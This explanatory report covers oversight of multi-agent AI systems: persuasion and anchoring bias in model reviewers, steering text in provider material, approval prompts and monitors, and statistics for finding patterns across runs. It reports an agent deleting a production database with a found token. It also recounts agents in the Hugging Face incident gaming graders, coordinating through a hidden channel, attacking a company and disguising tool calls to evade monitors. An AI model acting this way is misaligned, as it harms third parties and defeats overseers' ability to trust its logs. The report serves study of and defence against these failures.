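Of these, persuasion is the closest to a tilted brief, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim despite the instruction. The effect was almost the same, at 17.7 points, when the researchers excluded runs that broke the rules and runs in which the model never tried to persuade. A bigger problem is that the submitting model could keep arguing after a rejection, while runs without an instruction ended at the first decision, so part of each increase may come from having more attempts.

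The same paper tested persuasion between two agents doing research side by side, which is closer to the effect of scope. One agent secretly tried to steer the other's work in an unproductive direction. On average, this raised by 21.4 percentage points the share of runs in which the second agent changed course. The increase ranged from more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked with a copy of itself to little or no detectable effect when several other models were the persuader.

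These experiments measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show how often models do it unprompted. A reviewer can also misjudge work when nobody is trying to influence it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score below 4. The researchers picked that score at random, so it carried no information about the text's quality.

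Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they were shown the earlier score. The share of passes fell by 22.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14.4 for GPT-4.1, but two of the Llama models showed no clear change in passes. In a separate test on a company's own data, an incorrect earlier label made 10.18% of otherwise correct judgements wrong. When the team added a warning to disregard the earlier score, the scores shifted just as much. A root agent that tells the checker "the first version of this report was weak" could unintentionally have a similar effect.

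Those models are about a year old or more, but newer ones still seem to have the problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on model reviewers. The median 2026 model changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

The checker's stated reasons may not reveal the bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels identifying who wrote an answer changed model reviewers' verdicts. The reviewers usually didn't mention the label in any of their explanations, and rarely mentioned it in more than 2% of them.

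### How far a provider can steer a recommendation

Supplier A has an interest in the result and controls its own website, which the researchers read. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested how much a provider in this position can influence the result. An assistant running on GPT-5 helped a user choose among three options, and the provider of one option could add text only to that option's material. The provider couldn't change the facts about any option or see the user's private information.

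The researchers compared ordinary material with material containing steering text in three test environments. Six models played the user, with 144 matched decisions per model in each condition. The researchers measured whether the user authorised the provider's option, a stricter test than whether the assistant recommended it.

| Test environment | Authorised with ordinary material | Authorised with steering text | Gain in points |
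|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | +77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | +47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | +33.7 |

The gain was positive for every simulated user in every environment. Users authorised the steered option less often when it was worse than the others on quality and cost, though some still did. All the options met the user's essential requirements.

These effects are very large, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to real buyers, because models played all the users, and a purchasing manager who has dealt with A before knows things a simulated user doesn't. The assistant's behaviour is better evidence, because the assistant was a real model reading the kind of text it might find online. In PARE, it recommended the provider's option in 42.9% of cases with ordinary material and in 99.8% with the steering text.

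In this experiment, the assistant received the text directly, not through a brief. But if the root agent reads A's website before it delegates, a slant from that page could enter every researcher's brief, including that of the researcher who never visits the site.

### The mailing list that never existed

The influence can be unintentional and can pass between agents without a message. In AI Village, a public experiment, models from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory. In 2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

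All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

Unlike the tilted briefs above, this case began with a false statement, but most of what the agents did next was sensible given what each could see. Reid and colleagues explain that every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. The belief also persisted in the agents' memory. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* includes a message in which an organiser told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the lost sign-ups and that all of them had then recorded the claim.

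Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how these memories work. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to write down, and it summarises its notes when they grow too long. The summary keeps the conclusion but may drop the doubts attached to it. In a later project, the agents offered a tool for checking benefits to the charity Heifer International and received a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. They recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful and left a note instructing their later sessions to mention it in all messages. By the end, they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

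Newer models may invent less than those in the 2025 case, but a shared file that doesn't show where it came from could still mislead them. In the supplier run, the root agent might save a draft ranking as `preferred_suppliers`, with A at the top. A researcher who found the file could reasonably take it for company policy. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each shared file with its author and the evidence behind it, which would have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a real export.

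### Whether a good reviewer would notice

Where one answer is clearly right, as when A can't produce a safety certificate, an experienced purchasing manager would recognise a bad recommendation whatever the brief said. Wang and colleagues found the same with simulated users, who rejected every replayed proposal whose configuration didn't fit their needs, however much detail it contained.

A clear standard doesn't always protect a reviewer, though. The random earlier score affected code review least, lowering scores by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for other kinds of text. But in Smith and colleagues' experiments, persuasion worked best on code reviewers, even though the code contained a known type of security flaw. The results may differ because those reviewers faced an agent that could argue back.

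The objection is much weaker where several answers are defensible. If A, B and C tie at 7.5, A is a good choice, so the manager has no bad recommendation to recognise and could check every fact about A without finding an error. Framing can also sway people's own judgement in such cases. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' ratings of AI models depended more on what the researchers had led them to expect than on how well the models performed. The effect was largest in the most open-ended of three tasks, although task order may partly explain that.

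If the suppliers are equally good, a tilt does very little harm to the manager in a single purchase, but it denies B a fair chance at the contract. A company that uses the same agents for hundreds of purchases could also end up depending on one supplier without anyone having decided that it should.

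## What approving single actions catches and misses

Products that ask a person to approve an agent's work before it takes effect usually ask about one action at a time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval during the run. This kind of review can stop a single destructive action, but it is much less effective against a tilted brief, because every page the researcher for B opens can be harmless in itself.

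### The procedure

Products differ in the details, but action-level review generally works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command to delete a file.
2. Software compares the action with a list of rules, which may allow it, refuse it or leave the decision open.
3. If the decision is open, a person or a model reviewer looks at the action with some context and decides.
4. The software carries out an approved action. After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job.

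Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file write and shell command. In August 2026, Anthropic started switching most individual and team customers to "auto mode", in which a model reviewer replaces most of these prompts. If the model reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

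The context in step 3 matters a great deal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the reviewer approved 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

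Delegation makes consent harder to judge. In a sub-agent's context, the brief replaces the user's message, so anything in it looks like something the user wanted. Anthropic therefore runs the model reviewer when the root agent delegates a task, and again on the sub-agent's whole action history when it reports back. The reviewer can block the delegation, but at the end it can only attach a warning. This design is sensible because it checks the brief before the sub-agent acts on it. But the reviewer checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, and asking the researcher for A to "confirm" A's delivery record is neither.

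### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database and its backups with a single API call to the hosting company Railway.

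Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, gives more of the sequence. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation Railway offers. The whole incident took nine seconds, and Railway asked for no confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) explains that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS had its data back by 30 April, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

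The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* points out that part of Crane's account comes from the agent's own explanation. The agent's reason for the deletion is therefore less certain than the deletion itself.

A confirmation step is a good defence against this kind of accident. The reviewer doesn't need to know which agent proposed the deletion or what was in its brief, since nobody working on a test system should be deleting the live database. If Railway had required confirmation, that would also have covered any other agent that got hold of the token. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, but they were instructions to the model, and nothing prevented the model from breaking them.

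The prompt would have had to show what the command would do. According to Aquino, the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, so a prompt with only that name might have looked like a request to delete test data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

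### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Some harmful actions look fine even when the approval prompt describes them accurately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved this recipient and allows the agent to send files. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

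Hossain and colleagues tested what people need to see in such cases. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the approval prompt and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
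| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and linked this to the relevant log entries. Its adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than the plain log's, but the difference could be chance, as the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 higher. The gap between the short description and the full log was much larger, at 22.5 points. The volunteers were recruited through social media and knew nothing of the projects beforehand, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how professional reviewers would do.

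The same paper describes software that tracks which file came from which and flags a forbidden combination. In scripted tests, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its memory of those steps, it caught only 16. A reviewer who sees one action at a time similarly lacks that history. In the supplier run, a researcher might ask to email supplier A a questionnaire, and the reviewer couldn't tell that another agent had put the confidential budget in it.

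### What a monitor can enforce

Computer-security theory helps to sort out which rules a reviewer can check from which records. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a system run. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in the current execution, and it has to step in before a violation. It can therefore enforce only rules whose violations happen at a definite point. Theorists call these rules safety properties. Let $P$ be the set of runs that obey the rule, $\sigma$ a run, and $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps. Then $P$ is a safety property if

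$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

If a run breaks the rule, it has done so by some step $i$, and no continuation $\tau$ can undo the violation.

"Never email outsiders" is a safety property that a reviewer can check from the address on each email. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give another example, "Don't send msg after reading file F", which a monitor can enforce if it tracks whether the agent has read the file. A monitor that follows the whole run can likewise enforce the restriction on the invoices, but a person can't do so from the final request to send a file alone.

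The slides also list "Every request is serviced" as a rule that a monitor can't enforce. "Check every supplier's safety certificate" has the same problem. The monitor can't flag a missing check of C at any point in the run, because an agent might still do it later. A search that no agent proposes also never produces an approval prompt. But the company can rewrite the duty as a condition on a later action, such as "don't deliver the recommendation until an agent has opened a certificate for each supplier". A monitor can enforce that, and would block the recommendation if no agent had opened C's certificate. It wouldn't catch an agent that opened an expired certificate and misread the date.

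A rule such as "the recommendation does not depend on irrelevant wording in the brief" is out of reach even for a monitor with a perfect memory of the run. Imagine two systems that always give the same answer to the same brief:

| | Neutral brief | Slanted brief |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 recommends | A | A |
| System 2 recommends | B | A |

Only System 2 breaks the rule. But suppose both systems, given the slanted brief, run the same searches, open the same pages and recommend A. A reviewer who inspects every step then can't tell which system produced which run. To find out, the reviewer needs another run with the neutral brief.

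In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named rules of this kind hyperproperties. If $S$ is the set of all runs a system can produce, the system obeys an ordinary property $P$ when $S \subseteq P$, meaning every run passes on its own. A hyperproperty $H$ is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it when $S \in H$, meaning the runs pass together as a set.

| Rule | What a reviewer needs to check it |
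|---|---|
| Never email outsiders | The proposed email |
| Send the auditor only summary totals | The proposed email and the history of the attachment |
| Don't recommend a supplier before opening all three certificates | The record of the run so far |
| Don't let irrelevant wording change the recommendation | Several runs with differently worded briefs |

### Where the theory fits language models loosely

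In the table of two systems, one run per brief is enough to expose System 2. Real agents can give different answers to the same brief, so the rule has to be about probabilities instead. For any two briefs $b$ and $b'$ that ask for the same thing, it could require that

$$\left| P(\text{A recommended} \mid b) - P(\text{A recommended} \mid b') \right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the company will tolerate. The quantity on the left is the size of the influence defined earlier, with $b'$ as the neutral brief. A tester can estimate it for a few pairs of briefs, but not for every possible wording.

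Someone also has to decide which briefs ask for the same thing. The sentence "A is known for reliable delivery" may be irrelevant praise or information the manager wanted the researchers to have. A purchasing manager's request rarely includes the kind of precise rule that security theorists usually start from.

In other ways, the theory is too pessimistic about what one run can reveal. It covers rules a monitor can enforce with certainty, but a reviewer can often act on good evidence without being certain, such as a slanted sentence in a brief.

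The company can also require the three research briefs to be identical except for the supplier's name. Software can check this before any researcher starts, without comparing runs, but the rule would block some useful briefs, such as one that tells the researcher for supplier B about a recent merger.

The theory also assumes that the monitor applies its rule correctly every time, which people at approval prompts don't do.

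### What people do at the prompt

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. The company doesn't state how many prompts or users each figure is based on.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer might refuse those 5 and another 25 that don't suit the project, while a careless one might refuse 30 harmless requests and let all 5 dangerous ones through. Both would approve 97% of requests. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous.

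Anthropic tested approval of single actions with 1,053 paid testers on a programming task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The model reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Still, the artificial setting is unlikely to fully explain such a low refusal rate.

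Many experienced users don't see approval prompts at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the interruption rate rose from 5% to 9%. Some users therefore seem to stop approving each step and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong.

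That comparison has two weaknesses. Manual approval was the default, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, part of the rise may come from people who always wanted more automation but took a while to change the setting. Also, people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, who may have differed from the others at the start.

People adjust their attention to the type of request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access.

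Approving single actions is a reasonable way to avoid another incident like PocketOS. It offers little protection against a tilted recommendation, because the agents researching A, B and C only read. A request to open a web page doesn't show why the root agent chose that source. One interviewee said of sub-agents, "what instructions they are using, honestly, you can't really perceive that".

People could avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance, but this may not make them safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or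 "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

The group that decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the seven actions, and the group with rules blocked 39.6%. The rules settled little in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, participants approved 66.8%. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since a traveller who accepts an offer of $12 travel insurance may want it even though it wasn't part of the task.

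### Approving a plan or an outcome

A reviewer who carefully approves every step could still miss a harmful outcome. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people approve operations, while harm appears in outcomes. A log might contain 47 approvals and no indication of where the actions were leading. In the supplier run, the manager could approve every search and still sign a contract with a company whose certificate has expired.

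This argument holds for harms that build up over many steps or come from something the agents left out. It applies less well to PocketOS, where one operation did nearly all the damage and refusing it would have prevented the outcome.

People could instead approve something larger than a single operation. Huang points to programming tools in which the user approves a description of the finished software before the agent writes any code. Similarly, OpenAI began monitoring sequences of its agents' actions, as well as single actions, in July 2026.

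Some evidence suggests that people engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, and rejecting one may just be the normal way to ask for a change, but a plan also gives the reviewer more to judge. If the root agent proposes to compare A, B and C on price and delivery, the purchasing manager has a good chance of noticing that the certificate is missing, but would have no such chance if asked only to approve opening B's price list.

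Refusing a plan also rules out more than refusing a single action. If the manager refuses one email to a supplier, the agent still has the same goal and may look for another way to pass on the information. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, the manager could forbid any contact with suppliers until the researchers have finished.

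Plan approval has a weakness when agents delegate, because the root agent writes the briefs after the manager approves the plan. Even if the plan requires the certificate, the brief for B may weaken or omit that requirement. The company can catch this only if it can read the briefs.

The reviewer can also check the result against the original request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends comparing the observed state of the world with the objective and its constraints, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. This works for the certificate, but not for the claim that A is the best choice, which no document or database can confirm.

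Huang suggests that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the person has granted the agent a licence rather than defined a task. That standard is too strict to be useful, since it would rule out most requests for advice. The manager can specify the certificate, the budget and the delivery date, and have software or a person check all three, but choosing among the suppliers that pass still takes judgement.

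## Patterns visible only across many runs

If a slanted brief raises A's chance of winning from 33.3% to 38.3%, it changes the recommendation in about one run in twenty. The trace doesn't show which runs changed, and, as calculated earlier, a single recommendation of A barely raises the probability that the brief was slanted. The preference shows only in the count of recommendations over many runs, so a reviewer who handles one run at a time can't see it, however carefully they work.

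### Faults without a location

Faults of this kind include small, steady preferences and repeated omissions. Suppose the researchers read only English-language sources. For one purchase, that is a sensible way to save time. But after 300 purchases, the company has never heard from any supplier's Polish or Turkish customers, even though no run contains a decision to ignore them.

Agents can also split a large task into small ones. If a company requires a committee to review every order above £50,000, agents could place three £40,000 orders a week apart without breaking the rule. A monitor could catch this only if it kept a record of orders from earlier runs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers split the work into separate tasks that each looked harmless.

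A fault can be split between runs that share files. If a later run mistakes the draft ranking saved as `preferred_suppliers` for company policy, a reviewer of either run would find nothing wrong, because saving a draft is harmless and so is following what looks like policy. Reid and colleagues add that when agents from different organisations interact, a failure can fall outside any single organisation's controls. If A's agent had written the file, the purchasing manager's company might hold only half of the record.

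Comparing one suspicious run with one normal run doesn't help much, because runs differ a lot anyway. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers started 13 copies of Claude Code in the same virtual world and let each run for 30 hours. The starting conditions were identical, but the copies took up markedly different activities at different times.

### How many runs it takes

To find out whether A's share has risen, a tester counts the recommendations and asks whether the count is too high to be chance. The number of runs this takes depends on two choices. The tester has to decide how often to accept a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5% of the time, counting apparent falls as well as rises (a two-sided test). The tester also has to decide how often the test should detect a real rise of a given size, usually 80% of the time, which statisticians call the test's power. If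 $p_0$ is the baseline share and $p_1$ the new one, the test needs about this many runs:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ comes from the 5% and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ from the 80%. The square roots measure how much the results vary from run to run. With $p_0$ at one third and $p_1$ five percentage points higher, the fraction is about 26.7, and squaring it gives 711 runs.

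This assumes that the tester already knows the baseline. If the three suppliers are equally good, it is a third, but real suppliers seldom are. The tester then has to estimate the baseline from a second group of runs, for example with a neutral brief, and that estimate scatters too. With $\bar p$ as the average of the two shares, each group needs

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

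runs, which comes to about 1,443.

| Rise in A's share | Baseline | Runs to examine | Total runs if reviewers examine 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Known | 711 | 14,200 |
| 5 points | Unknown | 2,886 (two groups of 1,443) | 57,700 |
| 2.5 points | Known | 2,820 | 56,400 |

A company making 30 purchases a week would reach 711 runs in under six months and 14,200 in about nine years. Software can measure A's share by counting the recommendations in every run, so no one has to read them. The last column applies to features that a person can find only by reading the run, such as a slanted sentence in a brief.

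Even a clear rise wouldn't prove that the briefs were biased, because A may have cut its prices. The company would have to look at the runs themselves to find out.

### Divided reviewers and mixed tasks

Suppose ten reviewers each check 71 of the 711 runs and don't share their results. Each would see, on average, about 24 recommendations of A without a tilt and 27 with one. A reviewer who ran the same test on only their own runs would have a 15% chance of detecting the tilt.

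The chance that at least one of the ten reviewers raises an alarm is about 81% with the tilt and about 40% without it, because each reviewer has a 5% chance of a false alarm. One alarm from ten separate reviewers is therefore weak evidence. If they added up their ten counts, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the tilt, with a false-alarm rate of only 5%.

Adding up results across runs works only if the tasks are comparable. Suppose A delivers fast and deserves to win half of all urgent orders but only a quarter of routine ones. When a third of the orders are urgent, A wins 33.3% overall. If a busy season raises the share of urgent orders to 53%, A's share rises to 38.3% even though the briefs are neutral. A change in the mix of orders could also hide a real bias. The tester can avoid both mistakes by analyzing urgent and routine orders separately.

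The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is false if they read the same shared file. If runs come in batches of $m$ that share a file, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same batch, the tester has to multiply the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95, so the tester needs about 1,390 runs instead of 711.

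### Testing many patterns at once

A company that tests for 100 patterns at the 5% level should expect about five alarms even if none of the patterns is real. Testing for one pattern every week creates the same problem. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, $z_{\alpha/2}$ rises from 1.96 to 3.48, and detecting the five-point rise takes about 1,680 runs, only 2.4 times as many as a single test needs.

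A pattern found in a small sample of runs can easily be due to chance. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), software attached 2,289 descriptive tags to 32 runs by a programming agent. In 4 of the 16 unsuccessful runs and 1 of the 16 successful ones, the agent recognised that it didn't know something and then submitted its work anyway. This behaviour could plausibly cause failure, but if it were equally common in both groups, a gap at least this large would still appear about a third of the time. The paper rightly presents it as a candidate pattern. If the true rates were 25% and 6%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 58 runs in each group.

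A good way to check for real patterns is to look for candidates in one set of runs and test them on another. If researchers picked out a coincidence in the first set, it would appear in the second only by chance.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and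 datasets.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the software that marked their work worked, so that they could fool it. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

A reader could have learned a great deal from one transcript (METR's word for an agent's trace), because the transcripts include the agents' reasoning. Many agents wrote excitedly about discovering the message board, and some recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anyone who read that line would have had good reason to stop the agent, without any statistics.

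The same reader couldn't have learned how many agents were involved or who was directing them. METR picked 30 transcripts at random and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments from a single coordinator, some through intermediaries. Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. A reader could see such an agent take the risk and crash, but not what the others learned from it. Even the agent that started the main board misunderstood its own role. It saw other agents posting and concluded that many had discovered messaging at the same time, so its transcript would have misled a reader about how the board began.

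The link with impossible tasks was also visible only across many runs. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A reader of one transcript would see an agent struggle with a hard problem and then misbehave, and would have to guess whether the two were connected.

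### False entries and missing transcripts

Some of the transcripts were also false in places. The agents believed that software would check their transcripts for cheating, so they worked out how to make a tool call appear as something other than what ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

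OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two organisations may be describing different logs. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither organisation explains the discrepancy.

METR's first set of about 285 transcripts left out most of the activity. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. To measure the gap, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and METR could trace only 3 of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

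OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR repeated the test and matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. This check is well suited to any company with two separate records. In the supplier case, an auditor could pick 100 shared files at random and look for the run that created each one. If a third of the files had no matching run, the auditor would know not to rely on percentages from the traces.

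### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI had evidence before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to agents that were using an earlier message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognize the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

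The company later used models to review millions of past runs and found that, in rare cases during training, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the rate of more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed roughly level and so did not reveal the increase.

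OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were so open about what they were doing, but it is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. Such monitoring would help the supplier company less, because a researcher who reads only A's website is not aware of doing anything wrong and so would not write anything suspicious in its reasoning.

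### Software for reading many traces

People can find unexpected patterns by reading traces, but it takes a long time. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers analysed 900 traces by hand. When they noticed something odd, such as a model confusing two columns with similar names, they wrote it down and watched for it to happen again. Traces typically ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Even at 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, each would take an hour to read, so reading all 900 would take one person about five months full-time.

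Counting actions takes much less work. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) used software with 184 patterns to sort the actions of programming agents into types, then took the median over hundreds of runs for each combination of model and harness. The medians give a stable profile of how each combination works, which no single run can provide. The supplier company could count how many pages the researchers open for each supplier, how many researchers the root agent starts, and how often the word "certificate" appears in a brief. If researchers opened twelve pages on supplier A for every five on supplier B, the purchasing manager would want to know why.

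Software can also shorten a trace by drawing it as a graph instead of summarising it in words. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a tool that merges repeated actions into one node, so loops and backtracking become visible. In one group of programming runs, the logs averaged 144,587 lines and the graphs about 46 nodes. Viewed together, 3,973 runs showed that agents sometimes reasoned at length before trivial actions and briefly before complicated ones. A reviewer who uses the length of the reasoning to decide where to look would therefore sometimes look in the wrong place.

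Counts and graphs are reliable, but they capture what agents did better than what a text meant. To find slanted briefs, a company would probably need a language model. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used one on 2,981 runs in which agents operated ordinary software:

1. A model read each run, divided it into phases and wrote a summary.
2. A model looked for recurring behaviour in batches of runs and merged overlapping descriptions into 15 patterns, such as getting stuck in retries.
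3. A model compared every summary with the 15 patterns and marked those that were present.

The researchers could then compare how common each pattern was in the 701 successful runs and the 2,280 failures. They didn't give the model a list of expected faults at the start, which avoided steering it towards them. But the last step worked from the summaries, so any detail a summary left out was also missing from the count. A summary of a supplier run might, for example, fail to mention that a certificate requirement was missing.

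Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, measured how well software can discover patterns on its own. Grounded theory is a social science method in which researchers label what they notice, group the labels, and continue until new material adds nothing. In their system, several agents apply this method to traces. On six collections of traces, the system found 73–91% of the failure types that people had listed, plus some they had missed.

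That is a good result for a first search, though it means the search missed up to 27% of the known types. The figure also counts types of failure, not individual runs. A system could discover that agents sometimes omit requirements and still be poor at identifying which of 700 briefs omitted them.

### Errors in the analysis

The Hugging Face investigation shows what can go wrong when reviewers delegate the reading. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to use agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, often with sub-agents of their own. METR spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript, although this also paid for analysing the messages. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself difficult to check.

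One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with an innocent description, the analysis agent didn't clearly report that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

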